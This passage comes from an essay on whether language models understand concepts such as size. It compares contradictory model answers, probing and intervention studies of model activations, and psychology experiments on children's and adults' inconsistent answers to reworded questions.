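The study makes a good case against treating definitions as proof of understanding. Definitions are common in training text, so a model can learn to reproduce one without learning to apply it. A model's ability to explain what "bigger" means is therefore very weak evidence that it understands the concept.

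Whether the failures are unlike human ones is a separate question. A correct definition is a keystone only if people who can give one hardly ever misapply the concept. That seems doubtful for some concepts in these fields, since students often recite the definition of a bias but fail to recognise it in a story. To show that models fail in a way people don't, testers need evidence that people who give equally good definitions do much better on the same tasks.

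Some failures may also come from difficulties that have little to do with the concept. A writer can break a rhyme scheme because they don't know it, or because they know it but can't find a rhyme. Language models read text as tokens, which don't directly show how words sound. If this causes some of the failures, models should have more trouble with rhyme than with game theory, where sound doesn't matter. Potemkins in all three fields would therefore require another explanation as well.

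### From potemkins to incoherent concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a second test, that models represent concepts incoherently as well as misunderstanding them. They asked each model to generate an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether the example was valid. The incoherence score, which measures how often the judgement conflicted with the intended example, ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models.

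In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. Its definition and its judgement agree, and only the poem conflicts with them. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4o wrote a bad line and then noticed the fault. A person who did the same would not seem to have an incoherent concept of rhyme.

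Interpreting a conflict therefore requires knowing whether the example was good. The table lists the four possibilities when a model tries to write an example of a concept.

| What the model wrote | It accepts the example | It rejects the example |
|---|---|---|
| A good example | Right both times | Conflict: the judgement is wrong |
| A bad example | Wrong both times, without conflict | Conflict: the writing was wrong, but the judgement is right |

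The score counts both kinds of conflict. A model that judges perfectly but writes a bad example in 40% of attempts will reject 40% of its own examples. If the score uses the same scale as the classification rate, this gives a score of 0.80, higher than any in the study. A high score can therefore come from a model that always recognises the concept but often produces bad examples. That weakness makes its grasp of the concept incomplete on an ability account, but the model doesn't have two conflicting ideas of what the concept is.

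The evidence for incoherence would be stronger if a model rejected good examples it had written, or accepted and rejected the same example when the question changed slightly. Even then, the tester would have to rule out a tendency to answer "no" and show that the conflicts involve clear cases. A story can be a doubtful example of a bias, and people may also change their minds about such cases.

A low score doesn't prove understanding either, since a model that judged by the length of names would never be incoherent. But at least one model scored 0.02, meaning it almost never contradicted its own examples, and this counts against a general claim about language models. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates don't show how often current models would define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

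## What measurements inside the model show

Contradictory answers show that something went wrong between the question and the answer, but not where. Researchers can try to locate the failure by recording and altering the model's internal activity. These measurements matter most if concepts are internal representations.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it on. In Meta's Llama 2 13B, each list has 5,120 numbers. The final layer turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. If a model retrieves the size of a piano while answering a question, that size must affect these lists somewhere.

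### How a probe works

To find out whether the activations carry the sizes of objects, a researcher would build and test a probe in four steps.

1. Collect many objects of known size.
2. Put each object's name in a prompt, run the model, and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the name.
3. Fit a formula, which is the probe, to predict size from those numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
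4. Test the formula on objects that played no part in the fitting.

Step 4 has to hold out whole objects, not just questions. A probe trained on comparisons between pianos and suitcases could learn that pianos are big instead of reading their size from the model, and would then do well on a new comparison between a piano and a lamp.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, applied this method to six numeric properties, including birth years, populations and elevations. For each property, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded activations about a third of the way through the model. They fitted the formula to the figure the model gave, right or wrong, so the probe predicts the model's answer rather than the true figure. Seven weighted combinations of the 5,120 activation values accounted for 91%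 of the variation in birth years. The best fit accounted for at least 79% of the variation in five of the six properties and 43% in elevation. When the researchers shuffled the figures among the people or places, the same method found no such relationship.

These results extend Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which found that Llama 2's activations predict where places are and when things happened. Birth years appear in text one at a time and in no particular order, yet the model's activations place people roughly along a line from early to late. Comparing two people's birth years requires this kind of pattern, even if a critic can call it a pattern in text.

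### What the probe learned and what the model uses

A good score may reflect what the probe learned during fitting and not what the model had learned before it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word a random label, kept the label the same wherever the word appeared, and fitted a second probe to predict it. The model can't have learned labels that the researchers made up, so they argued that only the probe could have learned them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

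selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an ideal case. Its probes were at least 99.97% accurate on parity (whether a count is odd or even), while the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The check isn't foolproof. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech and about 94% on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe tested, but another test ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Activations do contain each word's identity, and a probe that reads it easily can learn to match any label to that word.

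A random-label control must also preserve any shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which points in a model's written reasoning held activations that would lead to the right answer. Early points succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than probes trained on the shuffled ones. A probe for "which object is bigger" needs the same kind of control, because it might only read which object came first.

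Another objection, which applies even to highly selective probes, is that the model may never use the information they find. Heinzerling and Inui point out that, under mild assumptions, a formula could extract from the activations anything it could extract from the prompt. A probe therefore measures how easily information can be read from the activations. The number of letters in "piano" may also be easy to read, but that would not show that the model compares pianos and suitcases by the length of their names. Control tasks can't answer this objection because they test the probe, not the model.

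### Changing the activations

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses a direction by altering the activations and checking what the model does next. Heinzerling and Inui took the directions their probes had found, added a multiple of one direction to the activations around a name, and let the model continue. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the stated year should become later or earlier depending on the sign of the multiple, and a larger multiple should change it more.

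Researchers shifted Llama 2 13B's internal activations along one direction and asked when Karl Popper was born. Without the shift, the model correctly answers 1902. As they pushed harder, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the opposite way moved it to 1882 and then 1880. Populations changed more erratically. The model gave the German town of Zittau 40,000 inhabitants, then 10 million after the smallest push, and eventually 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The answers changed in the right order, but by very uneven amounts.

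The probes predicted populations well and elevations badly, but pushes changed the model's stated elevations more reliably than its stated populations. On a scale where 1 means that a harder push never produced a smaller answer, elevations scored 0.88 and populations 0.65. A researcher who had only the probe results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which property the model's answers depend on more.

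The pushes also affected answers to other questions. Pushing the birth year later also made the death year later, which makes sense, but many of the side effects do not. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, pushes scored 0.65 on average for the property they targeted and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model may have a general direction from small to large, which it turns into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. That would be close to an internal representation of "more", and it would mean that the "birth year" direction in that model is not specific to birth years.

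These experiments changed the figures the model stated but did not test its comparisons. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a model correctly answers "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" when the two men's activations are in the right order. This matters because the models that compared rivers often gave answers that contradicted their own figures.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

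In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied comparison itself. They asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which of two lengths or masses was larger. The prompt stated both quantities, so the models needed to understand only numbers and units, without knowing facts about objects such as pianos or rivers.

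To measure how close a comparison is, they define the quantity margin:

margin = log(first number) − log(second number) + log(first unit) − log(second unit).

The logarithms are to base 10, and each unit stands for its size in a common base unit, here the metre. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the logs of the numbers are 2.04 and 0.08. The logs of the units are −2 for the centimetre, which is 0.01 m, and 0 for the metre. The margin is (2.04 − 2) − (0.08 + 0), or about −0.04. A negative margin means the second quantity is larger, and a margin of 1 would mean the first is ten times the second.

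The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate near it. This held in every model, for lengths and masses, for metric and imperial units, and for questions with "larger" or "smaller". An exact conversion of centimetres into metres would give the right answer however close the quantities were, so the errors suggest that the models were using a rougher method.

The researchers then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other. They fitted linear formulas with different inputs to 20,000 comparisons of metric lengths. The table gives the share of the variation that each formula explained on new comparisons. "Close" pairs have margins between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

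| What the formula uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is bigger and which unit is bigger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units, in logs | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model relies on rough cues about numbers and units more than on converting both quantities to a common scale. The gap between 0.763 and 0.022 overstates the evidence for this. They fitted each formula to the whole range of comparisons, in which one length can be thousands of times the other. A straight line fitted to that range is almost flat between −0.2 and 0.2, so the true margin would explain very little there even for a model that always strongly preferred the right answer. The table's second row has the same weakness, explaining only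 0.063 of the variation among close pairs even though it contains the same two cues as the first row in more detail. A fairer comparison for the first row would be a formula that uses only which length is truly larger.

The figure of 0.763 is strong evidence even without the contrast. When two close lengths have different metric units, the bigger number always goes with the smaller unit. This is true of 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the second length is greater, and of 130 cm and 1.2 m, where the first is greater. A formula that uses only the two signs has to treat these questions alike. If it still predicts most of the model's preferences, the model is largely ignoring the difference between 110 and 130, which decides the answer. Some of the 0.763 may come from pairs that share a unit, where the bigger number is the greater length, so the model's failing is probably a little milder than the figure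 implies.

### Moving the number and unit cues

To test whether these cues cause the answers, Sasaki and colleagues looked for one part of the activations that tracks the difference between the numbers and another that tracks the difference between the units. They then ran three prompts at a time, took the number part from one and the unit part from another, and wrote both into the third.

Suppose the number part comes from a comparison of 50 m with 5 m, where the difference in logs is +1, and the unit part comes from a comparison of centimetres with metres, where it is −2. The sum is −1, so the model should name the second quantity in the third prompt, whatever quantities that prompt contains. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answers matched such predictions in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had trained the method to find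 parts of the activations that make the predictions come true, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. But rival explanations scored lower with the same training and the same total number of dimensions. One of them was that the model represents each length on a common scale.

The interventions support a more favourable view of the model than the word "heuristics" suggests. Adding the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units gives exactly the quantity margin, so a model that did this precisely would never make a mistake and would not need to convert anything. The interventions are evidence that the model does combine these two differences, though its errors on close pairs indicate that it combines them crudely.

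Other work suggests that the activations may contain finer information. Sasaki and colleagues could estimate the margin itself from the activations, much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than as a plain difference in metres. They also cite *LLMs Know More About Numbers Than They Can Say* (Yuchi and colleagues, 2026), which found that activations encode which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are in different notations. Neither finding shows that a model uses this information when it answers.

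### Whether the cues amount to a concept of length

A sceptic can say that a system with a concept of length would treat 130 cm as longer than 1.2 m, and that a weighted set of cues is only a substitute for the concept. This objection is serious on an inferential account of concepts, because the step from "130 cm" to "1.3 m" is as good a candidate as any for an inference that is part of the concept. A defender can reply that the cues differ from a shortcut such as choosing the longer name, which has nothing to do with length. The number and the unit together determine a length, and the model gives each of them weight in the right direction.

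This seems better described as a rough ability to compare lengths than as a substitute for one. The errors are concentrated where the two lengths are close, and an ability theorist expects success mainly on clear cases. But the roughness does limit the ability, since someone who could not tell whether a 130 cm shelf was longer than a 1.2 m one, with both numbers in front of them, would not fully understand the units.

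Written-out reasoning complicates the sceptic's case. Sasaki and colleagues also gave comparisons to a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason before it answers. In one example, it compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, which differ by only about 1%, whereas 110 cm and 1.2 m differ by about 9%. It converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. A model of the same size and family can therefore make the inference when it writes out the steps. The paper gives only representative replies, so it isn't clear how often this works.

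Swapping the order of the options would not reveal the cruder method. A model that gives the bigger unit more weight than the bigger number will choose 1.2 m over 130 cm in either order, so its answers will be consistent. Restating the question as a choice between 1.3 m and 1.2 m would expose the method, because the units no longer differ and the model would choose 1.3 m. Whether a test finds a contradiction depends on whether the rewording changes the cues the model relies on.

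### "Small" and its opposite in three languages

Translation is a demanding kind of rewording because it changes nearly every word of a question without changing the right answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of Claude's processing. It consists of 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable idea. The researchers traced how these features influence one another, proposed an explanation of how Claude reaches an answer, and then tested it on Claude itself. In all three languages, features for smallness and oppositeness led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the reply.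 Of the 27 features in the shared part of the explanation, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were among the most influential in all three.

The researchers tested each part by replacing it.

- **The relation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms. Claude then gave a word meaning "small" in the language of the prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat. Claude gave the opposite of "hot".
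- **The language.** They replaced the features that track the language. Claude gave its answer in the new language.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is hard to explain if the model has only learned which words tend to follow which in each language. The same feature for "opposite" also works with both "small" and "hot", which resembles the recombination that Gareth Evans required of a thinker.

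These results call for caution because the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six times. The researchers also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. Finding an opposite is also a narrower task than comparing two objects. A model can know that "large" is the opposite of "small" without knowing that if a piano is larger than a suitcase, the suitcase is smaller than the piano. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post, reports components in models of many sizes that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". Such a component could help swap a word for its opposite, but it works on single words and doesn't keep track of which object is bigger.

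### Truth probes under rewording

A model might represent smallness consistently without consistently representing which sentences about size are true. The result on negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) can't settle whether a model represents truth consistently, because a probe fitted to ordinary sentences may fail on negated ones even if the model represents which of them are true.

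In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fitting a new probe to each kind of reworded sentence. If the model still marks reworded sentences as true or false, even in a different way, the new probe should detect this. They tested ten models on four sets of statements or questions with proposed answers. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated sentences, reordered clauses the way Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translated the text into French and Spanish.

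On simple true or false statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores fell as the wording became less like the text models usually see. The researchers measured how unusual a wording was by the probability the model gave to the text. The decline appeared in every model family and dataset, and it persisted on questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Larger Llama models were no more robust, and perhaps less so.

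This is the best evidence here for the critics, because it suggests that some of the instability arises before the model answers. A defender can't blame every contradiction on a habit of saying "yes" if the model's internal representation of truth becomes harder to read when the wording changes. The researchers conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge that depend on superficial resemblance to their training text.

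That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. Typing errors and automatic translation can damage a sentence's meaning as well as its form. The probes also read only the last token's activations, though at whichever layer worked best, and a model may gather information elsewhere when a sentence has an unusual structure. A lower score therefore shows only that truth is harder to read in one place, and the model may still represent it. An order swap is also very different from a typing error or Yoda's word order because it turns one ordinary English question into another, so the study gives little reason to expect scores to collapse there.

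Another of its results helps the defender. Haller and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was true and recorded the probabilities of the two replies. On the simple statements, this measure declined more steeply than either probe did as the wording became stranger. So the replies became less reliable at distinguishing true statements from false ones faster than the activations did, and a test that uses only replies would overstate how unstable the model is inside.

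Haller and colleagues' findings don't conflict with the shared features for smallness, because those features represent a concept and Haller and colleagues measured something closer to a belief. Claude may use much the same features for "small" in three languages while a Llama model's marking of whole sentences as true or false varies with the sentences' form.

### One representation, several questions

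If a model has a single representation of something, changing that representation should change the model's answers to every question that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They could then see which unspoken words were active while the model worked, and replace one with another.

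When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The idea in the middle layers was therefore contributing to the answer.

The researchers also swapped France for China inside the model in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the same change altered all three answers correctly. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way or the method can't find the right directions for them, so the method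 may also have trouble finding how a model represents sizes.

Another experiment shows how a model can have information but use it for only some questions. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

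The model now implied two incompatible things about the same text, but this doesn't mean it couldn't tell Spanish from French. It had the information in more than one form, and different tasks used different forms. A model can therefore give conflicting outputs while still having the relevant knowledge, which suggests why its stated length for a river might conflict with its choice between two rivers. However, the researchers created this conflict, so contradictions about pianos may arise differently.

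### What an internal finding adds to a contradiction

Suppose a model says "yes" when asked whether a piano is bigger than a suitcase, and also when asked whether a suitcase is bigger than a piano. A researcher who has already found directions inside the model that track size can examine them under both wordings. Different results would point to different causes of the contradiction.

| Finding inside the model | Likely cause of the contradiction |
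|---|---|
| The piano is bigger under both wordings, and altering the sizes makes "yes" more or less likely as it should | The model compares the sizes, but something else, such as a bias towards "yes", outweighs the result |
| The piano is bigger under both wordings, but altering the sizes has no effect under one of them | The model has the sizes but does not use them, at least in that form, for one of the questions |
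| The piano is bigger under one wording and the suitcase under the other | The model has no stable view of these objects' sizes |
| No direction predicts or affects comparisons of size, for these objects or any others | The model may lack the concept |

A contradiction in the outputs looks the same in all four cases. Intervention matters most for distinguishing the top two, because a probe would give the same reading in both. A researcher could also look directly for the competing cause. The probe that predicted Llama 3.3 70B's lean towards "yes" before the model began to reason is a first step, but an intervention is needed to show that what the probe detected produces the answers.

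A critic needs the last row, which is the hardest to establish. A probe can miss information that sits at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear formula can't read. Removing a direction without changing the answer doesn't prove much either, since the model may hold the same information in another direction. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A defender's task is easier. If one direction tracks size across new objects, and altering it changes the model's comparisons as predicted, that is enough to show that the model does more with size than match words.

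Such a direction would convince someone who thinks concepts are internal items that the model has the concept, provided that it tracks size and not weight or fame, but it would not settle the question for someone who thinks concepts are abilities. A model that represents the piano as bigger than the suitcase but says the suitcase is bigger has part of what the ability requires. How much the error counts against the model depends on how often it happens and on what we would say of a person who made the same error.

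## People who contradict themselves when the wording changes

The first premise of the argument from contradictory answers implies that people who have a concept will not contradict themselves when the wording changes. Psychologists have tested this in many experiments on children and adults, and some of the children's mistakes look a lot like a language model's.

### When "less" seemed to mean "more"

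In *Less is More* (1968), Donaldson and Balfour reported on 15 Scottish children aged about three and a half to four. Terem describes the experiment in *Cross-Linguistic Studies of Children's Comprehension of Quantifiers*. The children saw two small wooden trees, each with one to five apples on it. The experimenter asked whether one tree had more apples than the other and, if the child said yes, which one. The experimenter then asked the same questions with "less" in place of "more". About six months later, the children saw a single tree and had to make it so that there were "less" apples on it.

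Only one child was consistently right about "less". The others tended to respond as they did to "more", picking the tree with more apples and, when they could change the number, adding some. They didn't seem puzzled by the questions. A child who says that the left-hand tree has more apples and also that it has less has failed an opposite-word swap, and the contradiction is as clear as the one between a model's two answers about the piano and the suitcase.

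The result held up when David Palermo repeated the experiment in 1973. Four of the 16 younger children (aged three to four) and six of the 16 older ones (aged four to five) knew the word "less". A year later he tried water, weights, poker chips and sweets as well as apples, and the materials made no difference.

Eve Clark proposed that children make this error because they learn the meaning of a word one feature at a time. A child might know that "less" is about amounts before learning that it means a smaller amount, and until then would treat it like "more". On this account the children had the wrong meaning for a word, which is a less serious failing than lacking a concept.

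Later experimenters doubted that children had confused "less" with "more". The children had only two trees to choose from, so every wrong answer for "less" was the right answer for "more", and a child who was guessing could seem to have confused the words. A child who took "less" to mean "more" would be wrong nearly every time, while a child who was guessing would be wrong about half the time. Susan Weiner tested children with rows of dolls and checkers in 1974, and all but the oldest group scored at chance on "less".

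Trehub and Abramovitch (1978) tested another explanation, that children like to pick the larger amount. They showed 18 three- and four-year-olds piles of household objects and gave them three kinds of instruction. The children had to point to the pile with more or less, make a toy animal do something to that pile (such as jump over it), or just point to a pile, with no mention of more or less. The children strongly preferred the larger pile even when nobody had asked for it.

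Susan Carey got a similar result the same year with a made-up word. She asked children to change the amount of water in a glass so that there was more, less or "tiv". They responded to "tiv" much as they did to "less", usually by adding water, and several began before she had finished the instruction. No child can have learned a wrong meaning for "tiv", so adding water in response to "less" is poor evidence that a child has a wrong meaning for "less".

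The preference that Trehub and Abramovitch found weakens the evidence that the children understood "more", as well as the evidence that they lacked the concept. A child who always picks the larger pile gets every question about "more" right, just as a model that always names the more famous river gets many questions about length right.

### Whether the children lacked a word or a concept

Other studies suggest that the children lacked the word more than the concept. Holland and Palermo (1975) taught "less" to 62 children aged about five who didn't know it. The children learned the word quickly and applied it correctly to new materials. Training can in principle teach a concept as well as a word, but the speed and the transfer are easier to explain if the children could already compare amounts.

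Comparisons between languages support the same conclusion. If English-speaking children lacked a concept of smaller amounts because of their age, children of the same age who speak other languages should lack it too. Wales, Garman and Griffiths (1976) compared speakers of English, Tamil and Lun Bawang, a language of Borneo, with ten children in each age group. The Tamil and Lun Bawang speakers did much better than the English speakers. In Turkish, the expression for "less" translates literally as "more little", and Terem tried an English version of that phrase on English-speaking children. She concluded that much of their difficulty came from how obscure the words "less" and "fewer" are.

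Schwam (1980) found the error in reverse. In American Sign Language, the sign for "less" looks like what it means, especially when the amounts are levels of water in a glass, while the sign for "more" is arbitrary. Deaf and hearing children who took the test in sign language understood "less" from the youngest age tested, but got better at "more" as they grew older. A clear enough cue can therefore override the preference for larger amounts.

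None of these studies proves that every three-year-old has a full concept of relative amount. But the dispute did establish that answers to "more" and "less" can't show on their own whether a child has the concept, because not knowing a word, giving it the wrong meaning and preferring big piles all produce the same contradiction. Donaldson and Balfour warned from the start that a child who fails on "less" may still understand that one amount can't be both greater and smaller than another, and may have some other way to express it.

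Testers of language models could use Carey's control. A model that names the piano when asked which object is "smaller" may have misinterpreted the word, or it may name the piano whatever the question. Asking which object is "tivver" would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that picks the piano again is probably not responding to the comparative.

### Toddlers and the last thing they heard

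Toddlers also often change their answer when the order of two options is reversed. *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019), from the University of California, Irvine, describes a study led by the university's researchers, who asked toddlers to choose between two options and then asked again with the order reversed. Toddlers who answered aloud chose the last option 85.2% of the time. If that figure covers both orders equally, they changed their answer on at least 70% of the pairs of questions.

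When the toddlers could see stickers of both options and point to one, they chose the last option only 51.6% of the time. Sumner, one of the researchers, links the difference to working memory. A child with nothing to look at has to hold the spoken words in mind, and the last ones are the easiest to remember.

This is a good example of an appeal to performance whose prediction held, since removing the memory load removed the bias. The result doesn't show that the pointing toddlers were consistent, though, because a toddler who pointed at random would also choose the last option half the time. The questions were also about what the children wanted, so they had no wrong answers and could test whether an answer was stable but not whether it was true.

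### Asking once instead of twice

Children can also change a right answer to a wrong one when the wording stays the same. Jean Piaget's conservation task tests whether a child understands that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are. Gelman (1978) gives the standard version in *Cognitive Development*.

1. The experimenter lays out two matching rows, for example ten red checkers above ten blue ones.
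2. The child says whether there are as many in one row as in the other, and usually answers that there are.
3. The experimenter spreads out the red row.
4. The child hears the question again.

When one of two equal rows of objects is spread out, five-year-olds tend to say that the longer row has more, while eight-year-olds say the numbers are still equal. Piaget took the younger children's answer as a sign that they had not yet grasped the logic of number.

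Rose and Blank (1974) left out the question at step 2. According to a teaching sheet from ShortCutsTV (2011), six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when they heard only the later question. A likely reason is that an adult who asks the same thing twice seems to want a different answer. Samuel and Bryant ran a larger version in the 1980s, with a third group that saw only the final, rearranged rows. Children who saw the rows before and after the rearrangement but heard only one question made fewer mistakes than those who heard two, and fewer than the third group. They must have been using what they had seen earlier, which Piaget thought they couldn't do.

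The rearranging itself can mislead children in a similar way, because an adult who deliberately spreads out a row seems to be showing that something important has changed. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes a test of 20 children aged four to six in which those who saw the change happen seemingly by accident did much better. Roazzi and Bryant write in *Social class context cognitive development* that the evidence for such effects of context, even between tasks that make the same logical demands, is "virtually irrefutable".

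The repeated question explains only some of the children's mistakes. In Samuel and Bryant's study, younger children still made many mistakes when they heard only one question, and age made more difference than the number of questions. So the standard task makes young children look less capable than they are, but part of the weakness it finds is real. The same may well be true of yes-or-no questions put to small language models.

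### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Adults who have a concept can also answer differently when a question swaps a word for its opposite. In a survey experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, one group of Americans had to say whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62% said it should not allow them, but only 46% of the second group said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found more people willing to "not allow" the speeches than to "forbid" them.

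Each person in Rugg's survey heard only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves outright. But if the two groups were alike, at least 16% of people would have refused to allow the speeches without being willing to forbid them. A critic of language models wouldn't say these people lack the concept of permission.

People who answer differently when "forbid" is replaced with "not allow" may not be inconsistent. Forbidding sounds like passing a law, whereas not allowing can sound like just withholding approval, so someone could reasonably support one and not the other. Questions using "bigger" and "smaller" leave much less room for such a difference in meaning. The survey shows that people's answers can depend on words that look equivalent, but it does little to justify a model's incompatible answers about the sizes of a piano and a suitcase.

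### How adults compare sizes

Wording has a small effect on adults' judgments of size. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed people as they chose the larger of two digits, and people took longer when the digits were closer in value. Allan Paivio found the same pattern in the 1970s when people compared the sizes of animals and objects from memory. It takes longer to pick the larger of a wolf and a goat than of a wolf and a mouse. This suggests that people compare two rough impressions of size, which are harder to tell apart when similar, rather than look up a stored fact such as "wolves are bigger than goats".

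How quickly people compare two things also depends on whether they are asked for the "bigger" or the "smaller" one, even though they know what both words mean. They are quicker to pick the bigger of two large things, such as an elephant and a hippopotamus, than the smaller. With two small things, such as an ant and a bee, they are quicker to pick the smaller. Psychologists call this the semantic congruity effect.

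Rewording a question about size mostly changes how long adults take to answer. They make more mistakes when two sizes are close, but they seldom say that a wolf is bigger than a mouse and then that the mouse is bigger than the wolf. The parallel with models is therefore only partial, because close sizes and the word "smaller" often lowered the models' accuracy.

One reason may be that people can take longer over a hard question. A model that has to reply with a single word does the same amount of processing whether the comparison is easy or hard, so it might get a comparison wrong that a person would get right by thinking for another half a second. If so, letting a model write out its reasoning should help most on close comparisons. The better results with written reasoning fit this idea, though those studies didn't compare close pairs with distant ones.

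### If puddles are bigger than seas

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and models the same problems to see whether both reason worse when logic conflicts with what they believe. The five models included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which are now several generations old.

One task gave a premise about size, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and offered two endings, "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The first ending is true in reality but contradicts the premise, while the second follows from it. To choose correctly, a thinker has to swap the nouns and change "bigger" to "smaller", while ignoring what it knows about seas.

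Both people and models did well, and the researchers found no statistically significant drop in accuracy for either when the right ending was unbelievable. This matters for the inferential account of concepts because the models mostly accepted the step from "X is bigger than Y" to "Y is smaller than X", even when X was a puddle and Y was a sea. But they needed some help. One model, Chinchilla, relied heavily on belief at first and gave nearly perfect answers after seeing a few worked examples. A simple instruction also reduced the bias considerably. As with GPT-3 Davinci, a different prompt brought out an ability that the model already had.

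Judging by their probabilities, the models were still generally less confident when the right ending was unbelievable. They were also less confident on problems that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and problem type.

Belief had a much clearer effect on harder problems. Consider two arguments:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
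- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or hold chairs might not be students. The arguments have the same form, so it is inconsistent to accept the first and reject the second, but people often do. In an earlier experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues found that believability also influenced the answers of their human participants and all five models.

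The Wason selection task asks people which cards they must turn over to test a rule. In one version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is the D and the 7, since only a D without a 3 could break the rule, but many people choose the D and the 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In an experiment that gave the task to both people and language models, people as a group did no better than chance, while the models generally did better than the people. Realistic rules helped both, though the evidence was only marginal for two of the models.

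If sensitivity to content proves that a model isn't really reasoning, as some critics claim, then these results show that most people aren't either. But the results are a poor match for the piano and the suitcase, where belief and logic agree. Too much reliance on common knowledge can't explain why a model says that a suitcase is bigger than a piano.

### Noticing and repairing a contradiction

Someone who denies the parallel can accept all this and still point to two differences: people's mistakes follow a small number of patterns, and people try to correct their contradictions when they notice them.

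The evidence on patterns of mistakes is mixed. On the Wason task, people's typical mistake was to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made that mistake less often, but more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F. This gives some support to the idea that models make their own kinds of mistakes, although those mistakes varied somewhat with the scoring method. But children's mistakes about amounts are quite varied. Depending on the task, children have favoured the larger pile, the row the experimenter touched last, or their previous answer. In one study, they insisted that a bunch of flowers still had "more" because it contained the green flower the experimenter had added, even after she had taken another flower away. Models' contradictions also follow patterns, since a habit of saying "yes" or choosing the first name is as regular as any of these.

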